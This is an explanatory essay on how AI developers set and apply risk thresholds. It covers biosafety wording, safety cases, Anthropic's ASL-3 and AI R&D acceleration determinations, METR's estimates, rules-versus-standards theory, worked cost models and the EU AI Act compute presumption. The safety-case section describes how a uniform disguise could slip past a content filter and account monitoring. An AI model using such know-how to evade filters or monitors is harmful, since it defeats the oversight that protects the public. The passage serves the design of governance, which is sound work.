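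Pachocki did not name a limit. He suggested a successor to today's tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning as one possible milestone, but the proposal does not settle what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it, as Reuters noted in a report relayed by International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). On 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposed starting point for shared safety standards. It would use perplexity alongside other evaluations but does not name a cutoff either, so the industry cannot yet use this proposed indicator as a trigger.

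## Judgement-based triggers and how they are decided

Companies rely on judgement-based triggers for biological weapons, where no number reliably marks the point of danger. In May 2025, six of them set the trigger, in varying words, at a model that significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological threat, compared with the other resources those people have. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, sets out the companies' wording.

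### What the wording leaves open

| Company | How much help | For whom | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "material uplift" | A non-expert | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | "significantly assist" | People with a basic scientific or technical education | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | "significantly assist" | An actor with few resources | Not stated |
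| Microsoft | "significantly lowers the barriers" | A low-skilled actor | Not stated |
| OpenAI | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Novices with a basic technical background | Tools of 2021 |

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, every company's threshold describes the uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", so developers still have to judge how much is acceptable. Meta, the sixth company, is a partial exception because its threshold refers to "sufficient" capabilities to complete complex biological work, but someone still has to decide what is sufficient.

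Suppose 10% of novices with an internet connection can write a workable plan for making a pathogen, and 20% can with a model's help. The model has doubled their success rate, or raised it by ten percentage points. That means ten more workable plans a year if 100 people a year seriously try, but only one more per century if one person tries every ten years. Whether the uplift is "significant" therefore depends partly on how many people would try, which no trial with novices can measure.

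The judgement also depends on the baseline. If a company compares each new model with whatever is already publicly available, including last year's models, eight successive improvements of 10% will each look minor, though together they more than double what a novice can do. A fixed baseline, such as the resources available in 2023, prevents this, but the Forum warns that a fixed year may become too inflexible as the world changes.

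A committee must also weigh conflicting test results. For example, a model might reason like an expert about unpublished experiments but be of little use to a novice whose protocol has failed. The Forum recommends judging the evidence as a whole because a single test will rarely settle the matter, but it concedes that nobody knows which combination of results would. Developers also cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they test parts of the process and have to infer the rest. Because a person with excellent advice still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials, the Forum wants companies to use the threshold mainly to decide on further assessment and safeguards.

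The problem extends beyond biology. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria from established risk management. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues accept qualitative conditions as well as numerical ones. Two observers could agree, for example, on whether an untrained tester completed a procedure without help, even though that condition has no numerical cutoff. A company could therefore make its standards much less vague without claiming to know the probability of a catastrophe.

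### Procedures for reaching a judgement

#### The capability report

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, staff tested the model, trying to bring out its full ability, and compiled the results in a capability report with their reasons for thinking the model had or had not reached a threshold. Named executives then decided, with comments from inside and outside the company. Before deploying the model, they had to send the report and the comments to the board.

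The report makes the people deciding on a release commit to their reasons before they know how the release will turn out. If a later incident contradicts one of those reasons, everyone can see which assumption failed. Outsiders benefit less when they can't see the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines a similar document, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and notes that Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions to review one section.

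#### Structured expert elicitation

A committee cannot directly measure some of the quantities it needs, such as the chance that a novice completes a difficult laboratory step. In structured expert elicitation, a facilitator writes a precise question and several experts answer it separately, each giving a best estimate and a range. They then see one another's answers and reasons, usually without names, and revise their own. The facilitator combines the final estimates, sometimes giving more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers.

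Suppose five experts estimate the novice's chance of completing the step at 2%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The average is 16.4% and the median is 5%, so using the average instead of the median more than triples the result. The experts' reasons may matter more than either figure. If the expert who answered 60% assumed that the novice could pay a commercial laboratory to do the step, she was answering a different and possibly better question. In an ordinary meeting, the most senior person might have spoken first, and the others might never have heard about the commercial laboratory.

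The method reveals disagreement among the experts but can't supply knowledge that none of them has. Their estimates can't be checked against past cases of novices making weapons with a frontier model, because there are none. People who do well on test questions about chemistry may also do badly on questions about terrorists.

#### Staff surveys

Companies survey their researchers to estimate how much AI speeds up their work. The February 2026 risk report drew on such a survey, internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and doubts about how well staff could estimate the effect.

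According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in later informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

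People also seem to be poor judges of their own speed. *wunan's shortform* doubted an earlier Anthropic survey in which heavy users reported a median speedup of 2x and a mean above 3x, citing a METR experiment in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them. Both the tools and their users have changed since that experiment, but no one has shown that the bias has gone away. A survey could still help track a trend if the company asked the same people the same questions each month.

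#### The safety case

A safety case organises the evidence around a claim. Stelling and colleagues describe three usual arguments: the model lacks the dangerous capability (inability), safeguards prevent harm even if the model has the capability (control), and the model is unlikely to attempt harm (alignment). As models improve, inability arguments stop working and companies have to rely on the other two, which are harder to test.

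Here is an invented control argument for opening a chatbot to the public:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Public access will not significantly help novices make a known biological weapon |
| Argument | A novice would need about 40 detailed answers, and the filter and account monitoring will stop anyone who tries to get them |
| Evidence | The filter blocked 1,990 of 2,000 harmful test requests, and monitoring flags accounts after 20 blocked requests |

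The filter misses 0.5% of requests. If the misses are random, a user needs about 200 attempts per answer, or 8,000 for all 40, and monitoring will flag the account long before that. But if the ten requests that got through all used the same disguise, and that disguise always works, the user needs only 40 attempts and never triggers the monitoring. The evidence in the table is the same in both cases, so a reviewer should ask what the ten requests had in common.

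Writing the argument down makes it possible to find this gap, but the committee must still decide how much remaining risk to accept. A team that wants to release its product may not look very hard for gaps in its own case.

### The burden of proof

The evidence may still be inconclusive after all this work. The outcome then depends on the company's rule for cases of doubt. The rule may be to restrict a model only if someone shows that it is dangerous, or to restrict it unless someone rules out the danger.

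In the simulated network attack, for example, a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 31%. The failures neither show that the model can complete the attack nor rule it out. The company would therefore release the model under "restrict if danger is shown", but add safeguards or wait under "restrict unless danger is ruled out".

The two rules also reward different behaviour. Under "restrict if danger is shown", a company that tests badly finds no danger and releases its model. Under the other rule, bad testing fails to rule out the danger, so the restriction stays. A company that wants to release therefore has a reason to pay for better tests, but also a reason to declare the danger ruled out too early.

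How strict the rule should be depends on the costs. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, H the harm that a restriction would then prevent, and C the cost of the restriction, restricting is worthwhile when

p × H > C.

If a restriction would prevent $1 billion of harm and costs $10 million, a company should restrict the model when the probability of that harm exceeds 1%. If the restriction costs $500 million, the probability has to exceed 50%. A company therefore needs much less evidence to add an inexpensive filter than to cancel a release.

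#### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic made a decision of this kind in May 2025. Its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and all its earlier models had been under ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To assess this, Anthropic compared what attackers could achieve with full access to the model and what they could achieve with the online resources available in 2023. It assumed the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start.

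The policy required Anthropic to show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold to keep it under ASL-2. If Anthropic could not show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic had been able to clearly rule out the danger for previous models. When it tested Claude Opus 4, the model's knowledge of these weapons had improved enough that the company could no longer do so, though it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. It released Opus 4 on 22 May with ASL-3 safeguards and described the step as precautionary and provisional. It ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4, and kept the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

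ASL-3 had two parts. To prevent misuse, Anthropic filtered requests and answers for a narrow range of weapons-related content and paid outsiders to look for ways around the filters. To make the weights harder to steal, it tightened internal security, for example by limiting how much data could leave the systems that held them.

The trigger changed the safeguards on Opus 4 but not who could use it, and the public got the model the same day. Most users would rarely have encountered the filters, so the company could act on its doubts with acceptable disruption to its business. If the policy had required it to withhold the model, the same uncertainty would have kept a major product off the market, and the company would have been under much more pressure to find the danger "ruled out". OpenAI reasoned similarly in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold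 for hacking.

### A fixed number that needs judgement

People disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached one of its thresholds, even though the threshold contains a number. The threshold, in Anthropic's current policy, is for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. A company can reach it if a model could replace all of its research staff at competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles.

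Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the policy's conditions for the doubling:

- In one year, Anthropic makes as much progress as it would make in two years at the baseline pace, or expects to do so.
- The baseline takes account of the pace that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and of the fastest extended progress that it has observed without such help.
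- The automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

Only "two" is a number. Someone has to choose the measure of progress and the baseline, and decide what is "plausible", "substantial" and "likely".

#### The estimates

| Date in 2026 | Source | Finding |
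|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Acceleration by a factor of less than 2 |
| September | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| By early November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | About 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| 9 November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
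| 10 November | Anthropic's amended prospectus for its stock-market listing | The company has met the threshold, based on expected progress |

A system card is the test report that a developer publishes with a model. The figures from the Opus and Haiku cards come from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5, it did not designate the model as exceeding the threshold. But the September figure of "at least 1.5" is a lower bound, so it neither established a doubling nor ruled one out.

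*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Much of the gap between METR's estimate of about 1.9 and Anthropic's lower figures comes from the choice of models. Anthropic's system cards used released models, while METR added several that Anthropic had not released. According to thezvi, these raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Both used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so they were measuring the same kind of progress at different points.

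The index mostly covers tasks with clear answers, whereas the threshold in Anthropic's policy refers to overall progress, including work whose quality is harder to check. METR also warns that the index may exaggerate real improvement.

METR's baseline also differs from the policy's. METR compared the recent pace with that between March 2024 and October 2025, and Infobae reports that METR cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. For example, if the index rose by 10 points a year in the baseline period and now rises by 19, the ratio is 1.9, which is METR's figure. If the index had once risen by 12 points a year for an extended period without AI help, the ratio under the policy would be only about 1.6. Lorica adds that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowers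 the figure to 1.4.

#### How much is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. That share surely satisfies Anthropic's policy, which requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. A stricter criterion, under which AI had to cause a full doubling by itself, would not be met at a pace of 1.9 times the baseline, because 80% of the 0.9 increase would bring the pace to only about 1.7. With the same 80% share, the total pace would have to reach 2.25 times the baseline.

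Cotra thinks the company has already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She works at METR but did not contribute to its assessment or see the unredacted version. She also explains why doubling progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity.

Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more training compute. If each contributes half of the baseline pace and compute keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because half of 1 plus half of 3 is 2. Cotra estimates that they have to improve roughly two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. In her simple model these matter equally, so if the computing is unchanged, the work has to increase by the square of the desired speedup in methods, or four to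 nine times. Because ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, she guesses that the work would currently have to increase about ten times.

This is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, and Cotra finds the agreement surprising. The agreement is weak support, though, because her model has several adjustable assumptions and the survey has all the problems described above. The calculation is more useful as a warning that if staff say they are twice as productive, the company is probably nowhere near a doubling of progress.

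#### Who was right

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the risk report. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then. A strict cutoff of 2 gives the same answer, but the margin of 0.03 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimate.

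METR and Anthropic disagreed less than the headlines might suggest. METR had not established a doubling by July, and its October interval ran from well below 2 to well above it. A company that restricts itself only when danger is shown could have treated the threshold as uncrossed, but one that requires danger to be ruled out should have acted by September.

On 10 November, Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold under the words "or expect". It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. This makes sense because benchmarks lag, showing acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic acknowledged on 2 November that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

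But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. The filing does not specify which future models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

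Anthropic also said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Its policy contains plans for this situation, such as recording critical development activity and using AI to look for concerning behaviour by employees and AI systems. But Zinner describes no automatic halt to development or release.

### Warning levels below a threshold

A company can reduce its dependence on one difficult judgement by adding warning levels that trigger earlier action. The case for them is strongest where nobody can test the final danger directly. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 met its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons but not its threshold for novel ones. The company added safeguards against both. The safeguards against novel weapons may well have been sensible, but no threshold required them, so the company could have omitted them.

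Thresholds that describe a complete weapon also make it easier to conclude that a model has not crossed them. A company needs evidence about every stage from design to use to show that a model has crossed such a threshold, but it can conclude otherwise by citing a single stage at which the model's help is doubtful. This difference can bias the decision towards "not crossed" even when everyone involved is honest.

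A warning level would instead apply to one bottleneck and use data that a company can collect. For example, if novices normally take 40 hours to plan a difficult laboratory procedure, the company could decide in advance that a model that cuts this to 20 hours requires an outside review and stricter filters. The reviewers would then have to justify not adding protection, rather than justify adding it.

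Some policies already define levels of risk. Microsoft's wording of May 2025 distinguished medium, high and critical risk, according to the Frontier Model Forum. At the medium level, a model gives an expert "some assistance" with a known threat, and at the high level it gives "a meaningful uplift" with a novel one. Such levels let a company act earlier, but they also add vague terms that it must interpret. They reduce reliance on judgement only if the company ties each level to an observable result.

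People can measure a bottleneck well and still know little about total risk. Suppose a project has three stages with success rates of 10%, 10% and 1%, for an overall chance of 0.01%. A model that raises the first rate to 90% makes success nine times as likely, but the overall chance is only 0.09%. Strict limits on the model would be hard to justify on this evidence alone, though a review could still be worthwhile because a later model might remove another bottleneck.

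False alarms are a more practical objection. If a company monitors ten independent indicators and each has a 5% chance of firing by mistake, at least one will do so in about 40% of assessments. Staff would soon learn to explain the warnings away. The company could require a repeat test before it acts, or start with a minor response such as a review and impose restrictions only when several indicators fire at once. Publishing detailed bottlenecks could also show attackers where help is most valuable. Some levels might therefore have to remain confidential, with an outside reviewer checking that the company applies them.

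The measurements for research acceleration already exist. In September, Anthropic's own lower bound would have triggered a warning level set at 1.5, weeks before the company said it had met the full threshold.

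## Arguments for fixed rules, for discretion and for mixing them

Legal scholars have long debated the choice between rules and standards. Discrete triggers resemble rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, where drivers and police officers know in advance what is required. Judgement-based triggers resemble standards, such as an instruction to drive safely, where someone has to work out what is required in each situation.

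### Rules and standards in legal theory

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules and standards mainly by their costs. A rule usually costs more to create because the lawmaker has to work out in advance what people should do. A standard usually costs more to apply because the people it governs, and later the courts, have to work this out themselves. The lawmaker creates a rule only once, so rules become more attractive the more often people apply them.

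Suppose a good test for dangerous hacking ability costs $5 million to design and $100,000 to run on a model, while a committee without the test spends $600,000 on each decision. The test saves $500,000 per decision, so it pays for itself after ten decisions. If the test is obsolete after 18 months, a company that makes four release decisions a year will use it only six times, and the committee is cheaper, at $3.6 million compared with $5.6 million. If ten such companies share the test, they pay a total of $11 million for 60 decisions, compared with $36 million if each uses its own committee.

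The small number of releases therefore favours judgement within one company, but not necessarily across the industry. The choice between rules and judgement also depends on which decision the trigger controls. A company may release four models a year but suspend thousands of accounts, and convening a committee for each suspension would be impractical.

New capabilities are also a reason to favour judgement, because rule-writers need information that may not exist yet. When GPT-4o could complete fewer than two of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, nobody knew from experience how much damage a model that completed all 32 would do. A committee that meets after training can at least examine the model itself.

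When a mistaken release could cause billions of dollars of damage, the cost of writing and applying the trigger matters much less. A company should choose whichever method leads to fewer costly mistakes, rather than choose a committee to save $2 million.

Kaplow also has in mind a standard that an adjudicator applies to past conduct. His comparison does not cover a developer's committee that applies the company's own standard before a release, when the company profits if the committee approves.

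In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) concentrates on the mistakes that rules produce. A minimum driving age of 16 exists to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. It is over-inclusive because it excludes responsible 15-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it admits reckless adults. A test-score cutoff has both faults too, because some safe models will score above it and some dangerous ones below it.

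A more detailed rule can reduce these mistakes. The state could require a driving test as well as a minimum age, and a developer could require several tests instead of one. Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from whether the lawmaker gives it content before or after people act. Comparing a careful committee with the crudest possible cutoff is therefore unfair.

Schauer holds that people have a rule only if they treat it as a reason to act even when following it doesn't serve its purpose. By this standard, if a company withholds a model above its cutoff only when its staff also believe the model is dangerous, the cutoff is a rule of thumb, however precise it is.

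Schauer also describes a middle position, in which people look for the best decision in each case but count the value of having a rule as one of their reasons. A chief executive might believe a model is safe but still withhold it, because an exception would make the company's next promise less credible. The weakness of this position is that the revenue from one exception is large and immediate, while the loss of credibility is vague and easy to discount.

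### The argument for discrete triggers

Schauer (1991), in *Playing by the Rules*, defends rules as a way to divide power among decision-makers. An officer who enforces a speed limit can measure a car's speed and write a ticket, but she can't choose which speed is illegal. In the same way, a discrete trigger takes power from the people who decide on a release and gives it to the people who wrote the policy. The argument that this is a good idea goes roughly as follows:

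1. When a model is ready, the people who decide on its release are under more commercial pressure than they were when they wrote the policy.
2. Under pressure, people find it easier to reinterpret a vague standard than to break a precise rule.
3. A precise rule lets staff, customers and competitors plan ahead.
4. Outsiders can check whether a company has followed a precise rule.
5. A developer should therefore fix its triggers in advance.

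The first premise is plausible because a finished model has already cost a lot, customers may be waiting for it, and a rival may have just released something better. But commercial pressure can also affect how the rule is written. A company that expects to want to release its models can write a lenient rule, with a cutoff it doesn't expect to reach for years. Even so, the pressure is probably weaker when the rule is written, because nobody knows yet which product it will delay or how much the delay will cost.

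The second premise, the commitment argument, is that a numerical threshold constrains a company more than judgement does. If a policy requires risk to be "acceptable", a committee can gradually accept more risk without changing the policy. If the policy instead permits release only when a model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, the company can't release a model that answers 1 in 14. But it can still rewrite the policy, as OpenAI was doing in August 2026. This is a serious objection to any commitment that a company makes to itself.

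A company could partly answer the objection by making its rules harder to loosen. For example, it could promise that a looser cutoff will apply only to models whose training starts at least six months after the change. Loosening the cutoff would then not affect the model being considered for release. The company could break that promise too, but it would have to do so openly.

Commitment matters even more between competitors. Two companies might both prefer to wait for better safeguards, but only if the other waits too. If one promises to wait "until the risk is acceptable", the other cannot know when that will be or whether the condition has quietly changed. A promise to wait until a named test gives a certain result is a better basis for an agreement. This is why proposals for common limits, such as Pachocki's, involve measurements.

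Predictability is a weaker reason for fixed rules. Schauer thinks arguments from certainty and predictability are often overstated, and in AI the model's score is hard to predict. Still, a team that knows which result will require stronger filters can start building them before the model is finished. If a committee decides, the team has to guess both the result and how the committee will react to it. However, knowing the required result also helps a company that wants to train its model to pass the test.

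Discrete triggers let a company disclose less for verification. An auditor needs the model, the test and the scoring instructions, whereas an auditor of a committee's decision needs everything that could reasonably have influenced it. Outsiders still can't confirm that a model answered fewer than 1 in 20 queries if the company keeps both the queries and the answers secret, and a committee that published all its evidence would be fairly easy to criticise.

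Together, the premises support fixing some conditions in advance, particularly where companies need to trust one another. They don't show that the conditions will be good ones, because a company can firmly commit to the wrong cutoff.

### The argument for judgement

Supporters of judgement argue that a test reveals little about a system's dangers. The simulated network attack covers only part of OpenAI's written threshold for High, and compute doesn't measure any particular danger. A committee can combine such measures with testers' impressions, reports from early users and knowledge of who will get access. In 2025, OpenAI gave favourable metrics more weight than some testers' doubts when it launched an update to GPT-4o, which it soon had to withdraw.

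A committee judges danger from the same imperfect tests as a fixed rule, plus other evidence that may be worse. Psychologists have found since the 1950s that simple formulas often predict outcomes at least as well as experts do, for example in medical diagnosis. But those formulas usually draw on many past cases with known results. AI developers have few releases and hardly any catastrophes to learn from, so neither formulas nor experts deserve much confidence until there is better data.

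Judgement has a clearer advantage when dangers are unforeseen. Schauer points out that even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly can fail in circumstances its drafters could not have imagined. Suppose a company has cutoffs for biology and hacking, and testers discover that its new model is extraordinarily good at persuading people to hand over their savings. If the company followed only its cutoffs, it would have to release the model.

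Discretion helps here only if someone notices the problem, and a committee with a fixed agenda might not. Discretion also makes it easier to excuse ignoring a cutoff, because every new model differs from the last in some way and a company can always find a reason why an inconvenient cutoff was never meant for this one. The persuasion example justifies letting a committee stop a release, but not letting it ignore the biology cutoff.

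Tests also go out of date quickly. Once the best models solve nearly everything in a test, as with Cybench, a high score no longer separates the most dangerous ones from the rest. Nearly every new model would trigger an old cutoff on such a test, whereas an old compute cutoff lets increasingly capable models through. The company has to know which failure to expect to judge whether an outdated rule is merely inconvenient or dangerous.

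Developers can schedule updates, and a policy might set a cutoff to expire after a year unless the company renews or replaces it. This answers much of the objection if new tests are ready in time. If they aren't, the company has to rely on judgement anyway, and a procedure written in advance would be better than one improvised in the week of a launch.

The argument for rules is mostly about the incentives of the people who decide, while the argument for judgement is about what those people know. Both arguments can be right about the same company, so whether judgement improves a decision depends on how much useful information reviewers add and how much they give in to pressure.

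### A worked example

Suppose a company gives every new model a danger test, and one model in ten is dangerous. Safe models score 50 on average and dangerous ones 70, and both groups' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. Releasing a dangerous model does 20 units of harm, withholding a safe one does 1, and correct decisions do none.

If the company withholds every model that scores above a cutoff c, the expected cost per model is

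0.1 × 20 × Φ((c − 70)/10) + 0.9 × 1 × [1 − Φ((c − 50)/10)].

Here Φ(z) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from its mean. The first part is the cost of dangerous models that score too low, and the second is the cost of safe models that score too high. The total is lowest at

c = 60 + 5 × ln(0.45) ≈ 56.

A model that scores 56 has about a 1 in 21 chance of being dangerous. At that probability, releasing it and withholding it have the same expected loss, 20/21.

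Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the company releases 8 of them. It also withholds 247 of the 900 safe ones, more than a quarter. The expected loss is about 0.41 per model, and no other single cutoff gives a lower one.

Now suppose the company releases everything below 50, withholds everything above 65, and sends the models in between to reviewers, who are right 80% of the time for safe and dangerous models alike. The cost falls to about 0.30, entirely because the company withholds fewer safe models, now 138 per 1,000. It still releases 8 dangerous models per 1,000.

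This design would do better than the single cutoff if the reviewers were right more than about 69% of the time. But they would have to examine 42% of all models, and each review would save an average of about 0.26 times the cost of withholding a safe model. If a review costs more than that, the company should keep the single cutoff.

Suppose commercial pressure makes the reviewers more lenient, so that they catch only half of the dangerous models in the band but clear 95% of the safe ones. The expected loss returns to about 0.41, the same as with the single cutoff. The company withholds only 80 safe models per 1,000, but it releases 17 dangerous ones, twice as many as before. If a dangerous release causes a loss of 40 instead of 20, the expected loss is 0.74 with these reviewers and 0.57 with the cutoff at 56.

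The pressured reviewers also make the correct decision more often, 92% of the time compared with 80% for the careful reviewers, because most models in the band are safe and the pressured reviewers clear nearly all of those. A company that judged reviewers by their percentage of correct decisions would therefore prefer the pressured ones, even though they release twice as many dangerous models.

The calculation assumes that reviewers' errors do not depend on the score within the band, so that reviewers are as likely to miss a dangerous model that scores 51 as one that scores 64. In practice, a dangerous model with a low score may also look harmless in other ways, and reviewers would then miss it more often. If reviewers have no evidence beyond the score, they can't improve on the single cutoff.

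A real company also wouldn't know that one model in ten is dangerous or that a mistake means a loss of 20, so it couldn't use the example to set a cutoff. The example does show what the company would have to find out about its reviewers before trusting them.

### Four mixed designs

Rules and judgement can be combined in several ways, which differ in what the reviewers may do.

Under **a cutoff that forces a review**, a committee must examine any model that scores above the cutoff but is free to release it. The band from 50 to 65 works this way. Anterola and colleagues propose a similar cutoff for hacking that would also require stronger safeguards. This design prevents a company from overlooking a warning, but the committee can still examine the warning and dismiss it.

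Under a default with a reasoned override, the cutoff determines the result unless a named person gives written reasons for an exception. If no one acts, the model stays restricted, so anyone who wants to release it has to take responsibility. The company could accept only reasons that the people who wrote the rule had not considered, since otherwise the override reopens the original debate. It should also count the overrides, because making an exception for nine models out of ten would mean that either the cutoff or the exceptions are wrong.

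A developer can combine rules and discretion by letting judgement tighten a fixed rule but not loosen it. The committee can withhold a model that passed the test but can't release one that failed. This preserves the commitment not to release a model that fails, and still lets people respond to unforeseen dangers, as in the example of the persuasive model.

The company restricts the model if the model crosses the cutoff on any one of several tests. This design is fully discrete if all the tests are discrete, but a committee's judgement can also serve as one of the indicators.

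The worked example can be extended to compare the reviewers' role under these designs. With tighten-only judgement, reviewers examine models that score between 50 and 56 and may withhold them, and the company withholds everything above 56. With an override, reviewers examine models that score between 56 and 65 and may release them, while the company releases everything below 56 and withholds everything above 65. In this example, "careful" reviewers are right 80% of the time, and "pressured" reviewers catch half of the dangerous models and clear 95% of the safe ones.

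| Design | Reviewers | Dangerous models released per 1,000 | Safe models withheld per 1,000 | Expected cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cutoff at 56 | None | 8 | 247 | 0.41 |
| Review from 50 to 65 | Careful | 8 | 138 | 0.30 |
| Review from 50 to 65 | Pressured | 17 | 80 | 0.41 |
| Tighten only | Careful | 3 | 287 | 0.36 |
| Tighten only | Pressured | 5 | 257 | 0.36 |
| Override | Careful | 13 | 97 | 0.35 |
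| Override | Pressured | 19 | 69 | 0.46 |

A company that is sure of its reviewers should let them both tighten and loosen the cutoff's decisions. Otherwise, tighten-only judgement is much safer, since its results hardly change when reviewers come under pressure. Even if they approved everything, the company would only be back to the single cutoff. The override is the worst choice when reviewers are under pressure, because it only lets them approve releases the cutoff would block, and they are likely to misuse that power.

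In legal practice, making an exception to a rule seems to involve less assertion of authority than extending the rule, though Schauer warns that this depends on which mistakes one considers worse. He gives the example of a restaurant that bans dogs, where someone might admit a guide dog despite the ban or use the ban to keep out a bear. The restaurant's ban restricts other people, whereas a developer's cutoff restricts the developer itself. Outsiders should therefore be suspicious of exceptions to the cutoff, while extra restrictions usually cost the developer money.

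Under tighten-only judgement, the company in the example withholds more than a quarter of its safe models even when the reviewers do everything right. If the test becomes outdated and every new model fails it, the committee cannot override the result, so the company has to change the rule. The design therefore needs a procedure for updating cutoffs that is too slow to fit within a launch schedule but fast enough to finish before the tests become outdated.

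Adding indicators involves a similar trade-off. Suppose the company gives each model a second, equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first's. If it withholds any model that scores above 56 on either test, then out of every 1,000 models it misses fewer than 1 dangerous one but withholds 426 safe ones. The expected loss rises to 0.44. If it raises both cutoffs to 63, the expected loss falls to about 0.28, slightly lower than with the careful reviewers.

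A company that adds another test for a danger it already tests for should usually raise the cutoffs on its existing tests. That would be a mistake if the tests covered different dangers, because a biology test gives no protection against hacking. Adding a test also helps less if it shares a weakness with the existing ones. For example, two sets of hacking puzzles that omit the same skill will miss the same dangerous models.

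### The EU's compute presumption

The EU's AI Act uses both a fixed rule and judgement to classify general-purpose models as having systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The law presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Classification gives the developer additional duties but does not by itself prevent a release.

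Under the EU AI Act, training compute above the cutoff creates a presumption that a model poses a systemic risk, which the developer can contest. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes compute as one of several approximations for a model's capabilities. The total includes compute used for fine-tuning and producing synthetic training data, so a developer can't stay below the cutoff just by moving work out of the main training run.

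The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will. The second possibility matters because developers plan their compute in advance. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, notes that a developer may have to notify before training is complete, and therefore before the model reaches the market.

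With its notification, the developer may submit arguments that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. Orrick explains that the developer bears the burden of proof. If the arguments are not sufficiently substantiated, the Commission must reject them, and the model stays in the class. The classification is thus a default that can be overridden with reasons, but only by the Commission.

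The Commission can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria include the quality or size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

In the earlier calculation, one of two nearly identical models falls just above the cutoff and the other just below it, so the presumption covers only the first. If the models do behave similarly, the first model's developer could try to rebut the presumption, or the Commission could designate the second model. The law can therefore correct both kinds of mistake that Schauer describes, and a 6% difference in compute need not put the models in different classes.

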